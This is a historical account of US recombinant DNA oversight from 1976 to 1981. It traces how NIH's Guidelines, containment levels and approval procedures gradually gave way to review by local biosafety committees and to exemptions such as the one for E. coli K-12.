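# How Approval of Recombinant DNA Experiments Passed from NIH to Local Biosafety Committees

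## Recombinant DNA research and the bodies that oversaw it

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources in the laboratory, usually so that a host cell will copy it. Biologists first reported the technique in 1972, and within two years some of them were asking whether it was safe. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds a large share of the country's biomedical research, issued safety rules for the work, known as the NIH Guidelines, and kept the authority to make most of the decisions under them. From December 1978 it revised the Guidelines repeatedly, exempting whole classes of experiments and leaving most of the remaining approvals to committees at the universities and companies doing the research.

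### The experiment and the fear

A typical experiment starts with plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria often carry in addition to their main chromosome and that copy themselves independently. The experimenter extracts plasmids from a bacterium and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at specific sites and can leave "sticky" ends. The same enzyme cuts up DNA from a second organism, such as a fly, a frog or a human. When the experimenter mixes the two, some of the plasmids pick up a piece of the foreign DNA, and another enzyme seals the joints. The experimenter then puts an altered plasmid into a host cell, normally of the species that supplied the plasmid. Each time the host divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own, so one cell grows into a clone, a population of identical cells that all carry the insert. Biologists call a plasmid used this way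 a vector, and a virus can also serve as one.

Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, put the insert at one gene or less in a bacterium that already has thousands, so the resulting cells were not equal mixtures of bacterium and frog. The method could supply a single gene in bulk and in pure form, which no earlier procedure could do. If the bacteria could also express the gene, they might make scarce human proteins such as insulin or growth hormone.

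Concern about the experiments centered on the host bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, a species whose strains commonly live in the human gut and exchange genetic material with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warned that new DNA put into *E. coli* might spread through human, animal, plant or bacterial populations with unpredictable effects. Two kinds of experiment troubled them most. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to a plasmid, and so might put cancer-causing genes into bacteria that live inside people. Berg and colleagues said their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

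Two years later the official analysis, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), broke the fear down into a chain of events. The bacterium would have to carry the foreign gene, escape, survive outside, settle somewhere it could multiply, and reach other living things in sufficient numbers. The gene would then have to work in its new host and yield enough of a harmful protein to do damage. For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, NIH used illustrative probabilities of 1 in 100 for escape, 1 in 10,000 for survival and 1 in a million for settling. Their product is one in a trillion, even if every later step is certain, though the very large number of bacteria in the flask would raise the overall chance. NIH conceded that for many experiments it could not assign specific probabilities.

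Another argument, from evolution, was that foreign genes would usually slow a bacterium's growth, so faster-growing rivals would replace it. In NIH's example, a new strain that starts as 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent less rapidly than its natural rival falls to one part in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance was the exception, because it can help a bacterium survive. With cancer genes, the harm might not show for years, and by then the organism could be too widespread to control. In 1976 NIH knew of no hazardous organism that the technique had produced, and experiments to test the danger were only beginning.

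### From the pause to the Guidelines

The scientists doing the research were the first to raise the alarm about it. In 1973, those at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy gave the task to a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg had already given up a tumor-virus experiment of his own. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to find that some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment.

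In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer the two kinds of experiment it feared most. It also asked the NIH Director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

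The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 attorneys. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with safety barriers matched to the estimated hazard, and that a few experiments should wait. NIH had already created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which first met immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as a stopgap.

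The RAC spent most of 1975 writing permanent rules. It circulated a draft that summer, which most critics called too lax and others called too strict. In December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH's Director, Donald Fredrickson, then held a public meeting in February 1976, sent the RAC a list of questions, and released the final text on June 23. The NIH (1976) announcement put the Guidelines into force that day for the agency's own laboratories and for its grantees and contractors. The Guidelines were much stricter than the Asilomar text. For example, putting a harmless segment of the monkey virus SV40 into an *E. coli* plasmid required only minimal precautions under the Asilomar text, but the Guidelines required one of the two highest grades of laboratory.

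### Levels of containment

The Guidelines barred researchers with NIH funding from using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, cloning the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, making a plant disease more virulent, or spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally if that would undermine treatment. They also prohibited the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. Researchers could not grow cultures of more than 10 liters that made a harmful product unless the RAC granted an exception.

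For everything else, NIH relied on two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which used laboratory practices, equipment and construction to keep organisms in, and had four levels.

P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches, like a hospital diagnostic laboratory. P2 added limited access during work, a sterilizing autoclave in the building, and ventilated safety cabinets for procedures that produced many fine droplets. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward from the corridor, staff entered through controlled doors, and all work with open vessels took place inside cabinets. A P4 facility, the kind built for the most lethal microbes, was a separate or sealed-off area with airlocks, changing rooms and showers. Staff there handled everything through gloves fixed into gas-tight cabinets, and all waste and exhaust air was treated. NIH estimated that a P4 suite with two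 modest laboratory modules would cost about $750,000. Fewer than 30 facilities in the country had the potential to qualify.

Biological containment means using hosts and vectors that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The main system in 1976 was *E. coli* K-12, a weakened strain that laboratories had grown for decades. Singer (1977) explained its three levels of containment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

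EK1 consisted of unmodified K-12 with a suitable vector. K-12 does not usually settle in the human bowel, but it can survive passage through it, so the remaining danger was that its plasmid would pass to a bacterium that did live there. EK1 plasmids could not transfer themselves. For the engineered plasmid to spread, the K-12 cell would first have to pick up a second, mobile plasmid and then pass the engineered one to a third cell.

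EK2 required crippling the strain further. Biologists might, for example, make it sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients scarce in nature. Laboratory tests then had to show that a genetic marker on the vector survived outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 NIH had certified a handful of EK2 systems, but nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

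Each kind of permitted experiment required both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier might hold if the other failed. The table gives the main pairs for experiments in K-12. All rows but the last cover "shotgun" experiments, in which the scientist inserts fragments of an organism's whole DNA without first picking out a gene.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
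| Bacteria of minimal hazard that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 |
| Plants | P2 + EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 + EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 + EK2 |
| Primates | P3 + EK3, or P4 + EK2 |
| Animal viruses | P3 + EK3, or P4 + EK2 |

The requirements are stricter for sources more closely related to humans, and Fredrickson gave two reasons. A protein from a near relative was more likely to act on the human body if a stray bacterium made it, and tissue from a near relative was more likely to harbor viruses that could infect the experimenter. He called the second reason the more concrete one. The first assumed that bacteria could read animal genes accurately, which hardly anyone had yet seen.

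Scientists could sometimes work at lower containment levels. If they purified the wanted DNA to 99 percent and showed that it was free of harmful genes, either the P or the EK requirement generally dropped one step. Work with a thoroughly characterized clone could drop to P1 or P2 with EK1, provided NIH agreed that the clone contained no harmful genes. The RAC admitted in a footnote that "characterized" and "free of harmful genes" were unavoidably vague terms, so much depended on who applied them.

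### Who could decide what in 1976

NIH had considered doing without categories and having a central committee judge each project individually. It rejected the idea partly because the work would be close to a full-time job for the members, and partly because such a committee might decide arbitrarily and would bypass local judgment. Under the scheme NIH chose, several people reviewed the same experiment in turn.

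The first was the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, who assessed the hazard and worked out which pair of levels applied. Investigators had to raise the listed levels if they thought them too low, but could lower them only with approval from both the institution and NIH. The investigator also trained the staff, drew up accident plans, and reported serious accidents to NIH and the local committee.

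Each institution had to create its own local committee, called the institutional biohazards committee in 1976 and later the institutional biosafety committee, or IBC. With every grant application, and once a year after that, the committee certified to NIH that it had reviewed and approved the laboratory's facilities, procedures and staff training. Under the draft Guidelines, local committees were expressly not responsible for determining the containment level. Some commentators wanted to give them that responsibility, but the RAC objected, arguing that review at NIH would keep standards uniform. Fredrickson removed the prohibition but did not require committees to determine the level. A local committee could therefore demand stricter safeguards than the Guidelines did, but its view of the right level did not bind NIH.

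At NIH the application went to a study section, one of the panels that judge the scientific merit of grant proposals. Its members independently assessed the hazard and the safeguards, and could refer hard cases to the RAC or its staff office.

The RAC mainly advised on the rules themselves. It began with only scientists, and in 1976, at its own suggestion, it gained a professor of government and a bioethicist. It also helped decide questions about particular experiments. It could allow cultures above 10 liters, answered questions from study sections and NIH staff, and evaluated every proposed EK2 or EK3 system. Under the Guidelines, it could also certify those systems, although Singer describes the Director as certifying them on the committee's recommendation.

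William Gartland headed the staff office, the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities (ORDA). Under his June 1976 plan, ORDA would keep a central register of projects and check the paperwork before NIH released any grant. It could settle some requests alone where a precedent existed. Disputes went to a committee of senior NIH officials and, if necessary, to the RAC, and NIH's deputy director for science made the final decision. DeWitt Stetten, who held that post, also chaired the RAC, so the advisory and decision-making roles were less separate than the organization chart suggests.

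The Director issued the Guidelines and could depart from the RAC's advice on them. Fredrickson usually accepted that advice, including an 8 to 4 vote for lighter containment of DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates, but he was stricter on two points. The RAC's draft would have permitted release into the environment after tests that left no reasonable doubt of safety, but he barred release outright. The RAC also thought local committees might not need to examine P1 laboratories, but he had them review every laboratory.

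### A condition of funding

NIH imposed the Guidelines as a condition of funding, not as law, and the penalty for breaking them was loss of the grant or contract. Some public commentators had pressed for federal regulations, while scientists generally opposed them. Fredrickson left the question open because he wanted to be able to change the rules quickly as evidence came in.

Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. An interagency committee got its members to agree to require compliance from the researchers they funded, which each agency could enforce on its own grantees (Congressional Research Service, 1982). This requirement did not cover privately funded research. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of them meant to cover industry, but by Talbot's account none reached the floor of either chamber. A few states and towns acted on their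 own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied the question, then let the research proceed under the NIH rules with some additions. Elsewhere, companies that paid for their own experiments could choose whether to follow the Guidelines.

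## How NIH approved experiments before 1979, and what the 1978 revision changed

NIH used its grants both to enforce the Guidelines and to approve experiments. Applicants for NIH recombinant DNA research grants had to submit a "memorandum of understanding and agreement" with their applications, and could not start the experiments until the agency had approved it. NIH (1978) listed the memorandum's required contents in a February 15 notice to grantees, a revised version of an October 1977 notice. The other main record of the process is William Gartland's June 1976 plan for ORDA. The plan was a proposal, so NIH may not have carried out every detail, but the main steps are the same in both documents.

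### From application to award

In early 1978, a biologist who wanted to clone fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli* K-12 first had to classify the experiment. A shotgun experiment with mouse DNA required P3 and EK2 containment, and the biologist entered those levels in the memorandum.

For each series of experiments, the memorandum also had to give the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the host and vector, the person in charge, and the year of the grant in which the work would begin. NIH ordinarily accepted no more than two pages per experiment but wanted enough detail that a reader would not need to consult the application. The biologist then described the laboratory and its safety procedures, vouched for the memorandum's accuracy, and agreed to follow the Guidelines.

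The local committee reviewed the project before the papers went to NIH, but a university official, not the committee, signed the form. The official gave the date of the review, certified that the committee had found the procedures, staff and facilities adequate, and promised that the committee would keep monitoring them throughout the project.

An official could certify only a finished laboratory. If the P3 rooms were still under construction, the official instead gave an "assurance" that the committee had reviewed the plans and that no recombinant DNA work would begin until the committee had reviewed the finished rooms and NIH had approved a revised memorandum. Our biologist might well have needed an assurance, because NIH had observed in 1976 that few older laboratories could provide the airflow for P3 without extensive renovation, which it estimated would cost about $200 per square foot.

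NIH would not review an application until it had a complete memorandum. The application then went to a study section. Under Gartland's plan, the study section's secretary put a biohazard warning in capital letters on the first page of the section's summary. The plan encouraged members to reject any proposal whose containment was so inadequate that it was irresponsible. If members only wanted a higher level of containment, the biologist had to submit a revised memorandum and a new local certification.

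The NIH institute that would pay for the work then sent ORDA the application, the panel's summary, the memorandum, the certification and a request for clearance. ORDA either granted clearance or refused it and wrote to the applicant, giving its reasons and making clear that it was not judging the science.

Even when NIH approved a grant, it printed one of three conditions on the award, depending on the state of the paperwork.

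| Paperwork when NIH made the award | Condition on the award |
|---|---|
| No approved memorandum | No money from this award for recombinant DNA experiments |
| Approved and certified memorandum, with experiments due to start in the current budget period | Experiments must follow the Guidelines and the approved memorandum |
| Approved memorandum, but the laboratory was not ready or the experiments belonged to a later budget period | No money from this or any future award for the experiments until NIH approved a revised memorandum and authorized the work on an award document |

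Before the biologist could join any mouse DNA to a plasmid, the local committee had to review the project, the university had to certify it, a study section had to check the containment levels, ORDA had to clear it, and NIH had to issue an award authorizing the experiments. Each annual renewal required an updated memorandum.

A biologist also needed a letter from the recipient before sending a clone to another federally funded laboratory in the United States. The letter had to state that the recipient would follow the Guidelines and would not pass the material on, that the recipient's local committee had reviewed the laboratory, and that its funding agency held an approved memorandum. If the recipient had no federal funding, NIH required the same statements except the one about the memorandum. The sender kept a record of every shipment and gave NIH a complete list each year.

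NIH made most of its decisions from documents. Its staff were to inspect every P4 facility but would visit others only when they thought it necessary. For P1 to P3 laboratories, which covered nearly all the work, NIH normally relied on the local committee's finding that the rooms, equipment and training were adequate. NIH kept the decision about which level of containment an experiment needed. Local committees were therefore doing much of the practical checking before NIH delegated any approvals to them.

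### Why scientists preferred central review

According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, American molecular biologists themselves preferred central review. He wrote that they "did not want local committees to second-guess their experimental protocols". They were more comfortable with study sections at NIH's headquarters in Bethesda, Maryland, and preferred to have ORDA interpret the rules.

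Fredrickson also compared the American system with the British one. The Americans had written a long and detailed code, while the British had started with minimum rules and let them develop case by case, as common law does. Yet both countries had a national body interpret their rules, so the detail of the American rules cannot fully explain why interpretation was centralized.

This is a retrospective account of other people's motives, by an official who had come to believe that responsibility belonged with the research institutions. The RAC's objection in 1976 to letting local committees set containment levels is at least consistent with this account. The RAC said that standards needed to be uniform, which is a serious argument and may have been some members' only motive. But central review also meant that specialists elsewhere, rather than colleagues at the same university, would judge a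 scientist's protocols.

The scientists had at first rejected nearly all control by their own institutions. In Fredrickson's view, this made it hard to restore a balance between national standards and local application once central review became slow.

### Delays in approving changes

Fredrickson thought delays were inevitable under such a system. He said investigators were particularly annoyed that they needed NIH's approval before changing anything in an ongoing project.

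Gartland's plan had required permission for new recombinant DNA work and for any significant alteration to an approved protocol. By February 1978, NIH had a list of seven changes that needed prior approval:

- starting recombinant DNA experiments that NIH had not approved
- moving an experiment forward into the current budget period
- changing the level of physical or biological containment
- changing the host, the vector or the source of the DNA
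- cloning a segment of DNA other than the approved one
- moving the experiments to another location
- replacing the principal investigator

The list included changes that added no risk. It covered moves to stricter containment as well as to lighter. Gartland had been concerned about new DNA segments that might need higher containment, but the 1978 notice applied to any segment outside the original approval.

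Suppose our biologist found that the interesting gene lay on a neighboring stretch of mouse DNA. The host, laboratory and containment levels would stay the same, but the biologist would still have to clear the change with the local committee, get the university official's signature, apply to the institute that had made the grant, and wait for written approval. For minor changes, however, NIH accepted a letter in place of a revised memorandum, and ORDA could let the institute reply by letter without reissuing the award.

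Requests to handle a well-studied clone at a lower level of containment made more work. Scientists had to submit data showing that the clone contained no harmful genes, that it was the segment they had sought, and that the vector still behaved as it should. In 1976 Gartland had predicted that this might be one of the hardest parts of the Guidelines to carry out, because the data were so technical and NIH could expect so many requests. He called his proposed procedure a feasibility trial.

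### Why the rules stayed frozen

NIH could have relieved some of this pressure by changing the rules. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year but included no procedure for amending them. NIH's staff also lacked the power to make minor changes or settle questions of interpretation, a power Fredrickson later called essential in such a complex and fast-moving subject. He considered both omissions failures by his own agency.

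The omissions came from the NIH Director's wish to keep the rules flexible, which had also made him hesitate over federal regulations. He had little legal need for formal procedures, because he could issue guidelines to NIH-funded scientists without holding a hearing or inviting comment.

By June 1976, however, he had already held a public hearing on the rules and promised the public at least as much opportunity to participate as it would have if NIH were writing formal regulations. NIH was therefore committed to a public process but had not defined one. Opponents of the research concentrated on this weakness, and the rules, though meant to stay flexible, remained practically unchanged for thirty months.

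The need for revision was clear within six months. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists who drafted the rules should have consulted more widely, especially with experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. He also thought the drafters should have considered more carefully the containment levels for viral DNA, the list of prohibited experiments, and how the rules treated organisms that already exchange DNA in nature.

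Environmental law made the Guidelines harder to change. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider in advance whether their actions would significantly affect the environment. NIH had issued the Guidelines before completing an environmental impact statement because it judged that waiting would leave the public less protected. It filed a draft statement in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977.

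In May 1977 opponents brought two lawsuits against NIH. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked a federal court to stop all recombinant DNA research. The other suit, *Mack v. Califano*, sought to block an experiment meant to measure the risks. NIH won that case in March 1978, when the court found that the agency had taken "a hard look" at the consequences in its impact statement. NIH now had good reason to expect a legal challenge to any new rules, and it included an environmental assessment with the proposed revision it published that summer.

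### The revision of 1977 and 1978

The RAC began revising the guidelines in January 1977. It drafted changes at several meetings that spring and drew on a June scientific workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. By September it had rewritten the entire document, and NIH published the proposal for comment that month.

A two-day public hearing followed in December 1977 before the Director's Advisory Committee, which advised Fredrickson on broad policy questions. RAC members defended their changes. By Fredrickson's account, most critics raised questions about process, but some strongly challenged particular containment levels. NIH then held more meetings with experts on viruses and plant pathogens and changed the draft again.

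The revision then had to pass through NIH's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), where it met more difficulty than the original had. Secretary Joseph Califano's staff wanted to know how all the relevant law and administrative practice applied to it. Meanwhile, some environmentalists and other critics campaigned for more procedural safeguards, which Fredrickson described as a tax on science in return for permission to proceed.

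On July 28, 1978, NIH published a new proposal with the environmental assessment and a paper explaining why it had accepted some suggestions and rejected others. Talbot gave the length as 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's journal of official notices. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people, allowed 60 days for comment, and received 170 responses.

HEW also held its own hearing on September 15, 1978, chaired by the department's General Counsel, Peter Libassi. Afterwards Fredrickson and his staff, who called themselves the "Kitchen RAC", reviewed the testimony and letters and discussed them repeatedly with Libassi's committee. They met separately with environmentalists who wanted to press earlier demands, and with drug companies, other federal research agencies and members of local committees, all of whom had problems with the draft.

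The main result of the Libassi hearing was that HEW broadened the RAC's public membership and transferred the power to appoint members from the NIH Director to the Secretary. Fredrickson estimated that the General Counsel's review had added a few weeks and a little extra procedure to the process. But the review meant that nobody could plausibly complain that the government had failed to consult the public.

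In mid-December a telegram supposedly from the Vatican arrived at Califano's office. It read "Habemus regimen recombinatum", a play on the announcement of a new pope. NIH published the revised Guidelines on December 22. Fredrickson gave January 2, 1979, as the date they took effect, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, gave December 22.

### What the new Guidelines changed

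The 1978 revision exempted from the Guidelines the classes of experiment that NIH considered least hazardous, so the Guidelines did not require either NIH or the local committee to review them. NIH also lowered the required containment for many of the experiments that remained covered. This made those experiments cheaper and easier to find laboratory space for, but it did not in itself change who approved them.

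The revision was more cautious about moving oversight from NIH to research institutions. Fredrickson wrote that discretion and responsibility for observing the rules were "beginning to return to the research institutions", where he believed they belonged. The new rules prepared for this by requiring local committees to include people from outside the institution. But NIH had not yet given up much of its role. According to Johnson, many scientists working with K-12 had to keep sending it the details of their experiments until 1980.

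When Califano released the revision, he also asked regulatory agencies to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private companies. The Food and Drug Administration announced on the day of publication that it intended to propose regulations. Fredrickson welcomed these moves as a possible alternative to a new law, but acknowledged that NIH still had only a limited ability to protect the trade secrets of companies that submitted data to the RAC.

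### How the rules could now change

The revision also gave the Guidelines what the 1976 version had lacked, a procedure for amending them. Talbot, who was an NIH official himself, thought this was perhaps the most important change of all. It had five steps:

1. Anyone could send NIH a proposed change.
2. NIH published the proposal in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before a RAC meeting and invited comments.
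3. The RAC considered the proposal and the written comments in an open meeting, where members of the public could speak.
4. The RAC voted on whether to recommend the change.
5. The NIH Director made the final decision and published it in the *Federal Register*. From June 1981 the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which is part of NIH, took over this step.

Fredrickson noted that the procedure even allowed for the eventual elimination of the Guidelines, if the need for them passed.

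The revision enlarged the RAC, which would vote on these proposals, from its original 14 members to 25 voting members. At least six of them had to be knowledgeable about law, professional standards, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or related fields. HEW also appointed scientists from a wider range of backgrounds and gave every relevant federal agency a nonvoting seat.

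Fourteen new members, six of them not biologists, joined the committee on December 29, 1978, according to Johnson. They filled more than half of its 25 seats. The six non-biologists could not block a recommendation if the other members agreed, and the Director made the final decision.

Enlarging the committee also sped up decisions. Previously, the RAC reviewed technical questions, and the Director's Advisory Committee then examined the policy. The new RAC had members who could do both, so one meeting could replace two rounds of review.

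### Why the procedure allowed delegation in small steps

The revision of 1977 and 1978 took two years. It was a single package, so a dispute over the right containment for viruses or plant pathogens delayed all the other changes, including those that hardly anyone opposed. Under the new procedure, a proposal could deal with a single host strain, containment level or reporting requirement, and if it met objections, other changes to the Guidelines could still proceed.

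It was also much easier for RAC members to agree that one familiar class of experiments no longer needed NIH's prior approval than to support transferring all approvals to local committees in 1979. A full transfer would have required confidence in hundreds of committees and in every kind of experiment at once. After changing the rules for one class, members could consider the next at a later meeting if there was no trouble, or use the same procedure to tighten the rules again if there was.

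The procedure also addressed critics' main objections at the December 1977 hearing, which concerned process. From 1979, each relaxation of the rules came with public notice, a chance to comment, an open vote and a published decision. These steps did not prove that any particular change was safe, but they made it harder to argue that scientists and NIH officials had settled the matter privately.

No single early proposal addressed whether universities should oversee their own research. This put opponents of the move toward local oversight at a disadvantage, because they had to contest a series of narrow technical changes, each of which could look minor by itself.

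NIH used the procedure often, amending the Guidelines about once every three months after thirty months with almost no changes. Talbot cited thirteen revisions published between the start of 1979 and August 1982. Together, the changes loosened the rules, although nothing in the procedure favored looser rules over stricter ones.

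## How approval moved to local committees from 1979 to 1981

NIH loosened the Guidelines in three ways between 1979 and 1981. It lowered the containment that experiments needed, left decisions about experiments to local committees, and exempted some experiments from the Guidelines altogether. Talbot listed lower containment levels, fewer requirements for prior approval and more exemptions as separate differences between the rules of December 1978 and those of August 1982.

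A single revision of the Guidelines often made two of these changes at once, so they are easy to confuse, but they affected scientists differently. Relaxing containment requirements mostly saved them money on laboratories. Delegating approval to local committees saved them time, because they no longer had to wait for an answer from NIH. Exempting experiments also eliminated the paperwork, including any record of the experiment that the Guidelines had required.

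NIH could loosen containment and delegate approval separately. It could move an experiment from P3 to P1 but still insist on approving it first, or keep the experiment at P3 and let the university's committee decide when it could start. An exemption removed review, and because the Guidelines no longer applied to the experiment, it also lifted their containment levels and their limit on large cultures, unless NIH wrote in exceptions.

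### Four rungs of review

Each experiment that the rules allowed sat on one of four rungs, listed here from the most review to the least:

1. NIH approval: the scientist may not begin until NIH agrees, and the local committee reviews the experiment as well.
2. Local approval: the scientist may not begin until the local committee agrees.
3. Local notification: the scientist files a description with the local committee but may begin without waiting for an answer.
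4. Exemption: the Guidelines do not apply, so the scientist need not tell anyone.

When local approval was reduced to local notification, committees could no longer stop an experiment before it began. *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, an April 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that local committees usually met once a month. A scientist who needed approval might therefore wait several weeks. One who only had to notify the committee could start the same day, so the members might not discuss the experiment until the clones were already growing.

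The rungs concern permission to do an experiment, which is separate from reporting it to NIH. After 1978, NIH let local committees approve many experiments but still asked for the paperwork.

### The first decision leaves NIH

The December 1978 revision had already moved approval of most experiments from NIH to local committees. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, ORDA no longer had to review most experiments in advance. It still kept a register of experiments and reviewed the local committees' decisions, but it could do so after the work had begun.

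NIH let local committees make the first decision on most experiments before it stopped requiring the paperwork. In 1979, a local committee could let an experiment begin, but many scientists still had to supply a memorandum of understanding and agreement, and the committee knew that someone at NIH might read the file and disagree.

### January 1980: local notification for most K-12 work

The next large step concerned *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. In September 1979 a divided RAC voted to exempt most K-12 experiments. Its proposal would have moved them directly to the lowest level of oversight, where scientists would not have had to register them with their local committees.

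One opponent on the committee argued that dropping local registration would spare scientists some tedious paperwork but was not in the public interest. He also predicted that an exemption for K-12 would lead to pressure to exempt riskier systems.

Fredrickson, who made the final decision, rejected the exemption because it would have released K-12 work from other controls he wanted to keep, including those on large-scale cultures. In October he decided instead that scientists could do the work in P1 laboratories with ordinary EK1 strains, without registering it with NIH. Local committees would be somewhat stricter about experiments in which the bacteria might make a protein from the foreign gene.

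He also planned to write to the president of every institution with NIH grants, enclosing a black and orange P1 sticker for laboratory doors. He wanted the presidents to know that they were responsible for enforcing the Guidelines. NIH published its proposal on November 30, 1979, and the revised Guidelines on January 29, 1980.

Johnson noted that the revision lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments but not all, and that a large percentage of the scientists using K-12 no longer had to send NIH the details and only had to notify the local committee. The Office of Technology Assessment described the change more broadly, saying it released all K-12 work, or about 80 percent of experiments, from the memorandum requirement. Johnson's more cautious wording fits better with Fredrickson's plan to treat some K-12 experiments more strictly than others, although Fredrickson meant the local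 committees to apply the extra care.

Both Fredrickson's arrangement and the RAC's let a scientist begin without asking anyone, but Fredrickson's local notification kept two controls that the RAC's exemption would have removed. The local committee had a description of the experiment and could object to it. The experiment also remained subject to the Guidelines, so a scientist who ignored the P1 practices was breaking a condition of the institution's funding.

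### November 1980: the end of registration at NIH

NIH published the next general revision on November 21, 1980. It lowered the physical containment required for experiments in additional host cells. More significantly, it changed reporting by abolishing the memorandum of understanding and agreement.

Before the November revision, the memorandum applied to only 15 to 20 percent of experiments, because the January revision had ended NIH's record of most work with K-12, a familiar, weakened strain. NIH considered the remaining experiments potentially the most risky. The November revision ended NIH's record of these too, and although it affected fewer experiments than the January revision, NIH probably lost more useful information.

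After November, NIH neither registered nor reviewed experiments for which the Guidelines specified a containment level. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 97 percent of permitted experiments were of this kind. The other 3 percent or so still needed NIH's permission, some because the Guidelines assigned them no level.

The reasoning was that NIH did not need to repeat a decision it had already written into the rules. If the Guidelines listed an experiment at P2, a local committee could look that up as well as an NIH official could. This argument is reasonable for straightforward cases, but some of the rules had always depended on vague terms, such as whether a clone was well "characterized", which required committees to use judgment. The November revision left more of those judgments to local committees and removed the paperwork NIH could have used to compare them.

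The Office of Technology Assessment also estimated that fewer than 15 percent of permitted experiments needed a local committee's approval before they began, and that about 85 percent could take place at the lowest levels of physical and biological containment. Together with the 97 percent figure, this means that by the end of 1980 scientists could start more than four in five permitted experiments without anyone's prior permission. They now had to inform their local committee instead of NIH, but they did not need its approval to begin a typical experiment.

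The agency thought NIH had reduced central oversight "to the point where almost none remains", but did not object. It judged the rules flexible and the burden on researchers small, and considered the remaining burdens reasonable while concern about the risks continued.

### Committees at companies

Most companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily. In May 1979 the RAC voted 9 to 6, with 6 abstentions, to support the principle of requiring institutions without NIH funding to comply. Califano, the HEW Secretary, decided to continue developing a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980. Under this scheme a company could send NIH a list of its local committee's members, and NIH would check that the committee met the requirements. Talbot reported in 1983 that 51 companies had registered committees.

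NIH soon delegated part of the decision on large-scale work to these committees. A company following the Guidelines had to seek NIH's approval to grow more than 10 liters of an engineered organism. Until September 1980, its application included details of the containment equipment. The RAC then changed its procedures so that the company only had to name the large-scale containment level it would use. The RAC still judged whether the company had characterized the DNA rigorously, whether harmful sequences were absent, and whether the proposed level was right. The company's own committee judged whether the plant met that level.

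NIH still set the required containment level, which did not change, but local committees now checked whether the facilities met it. NIH had made some early approvals conditional on a right to inspect the facilities, and had carried out at least one inspection. Under the new procedure, a RAC working group could visit companies from time to time, but only to gather information.

NIH could not penalize a company even if the visitors found that it was breaking the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, complained in 1980 that voluntary compliance was "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was giving its approval without any authority behind it.

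The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies nevertheless had good reasons to comply. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the Guidelines as the standard of care, and the industry wanted to avoid giving Congress a reason to legislate. Drug companies had to take similar precautions anyway to keep their products free of contamination. The agency worried more about new firms, whose managers had not lived through the years when a federal law seemed inevitable and might be more inclined to take shortcuts.

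### July 1981: exemption, and the local committees' letter

The RAC first voted to exempt E. coli K-12 research from the Guidelines in September 1979. NIH exempted it on July 1, 1981, along with research in a few other host systems.

This time, according to Johnson, the RAC voted for the exemption in response to a letter from representatives of the local committees. She did not give their arguments or say how many committees they represented.

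One likely motive was workload. Since January 1980, only the local committees had received notice of most K-12 experiments, which made up the bulk of the field. They were filing descriptions of work already begun, under the lightest containment the rules offered. A committee could reasonably have concluded that this took time away from the experiments it had to approve. This is an inference from the committees' position, and Johnson did not report it.

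The letter is also hard to weigh as evidence that the exemption was safe. Committee members had seen more of these experiments than anyone at NIH, so their view that review was unnecessary would have been well informed. But the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that a local committee might consist mostly of the investigator's colleagues. Such members would have had their own reasons to want fewer rules. The letter does at least show that NIH was not simply pushing unwanted work onto reluctant institutions, since some of the people it had made responsible for review were asking to do less of it.

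The 1979 prediction that a K-12 exemption would lead to others was partly right, because NIH exempted other host systems in the same revision. The opponent had feared that these systems would carry greater risks, but their exemption does not show that they did.

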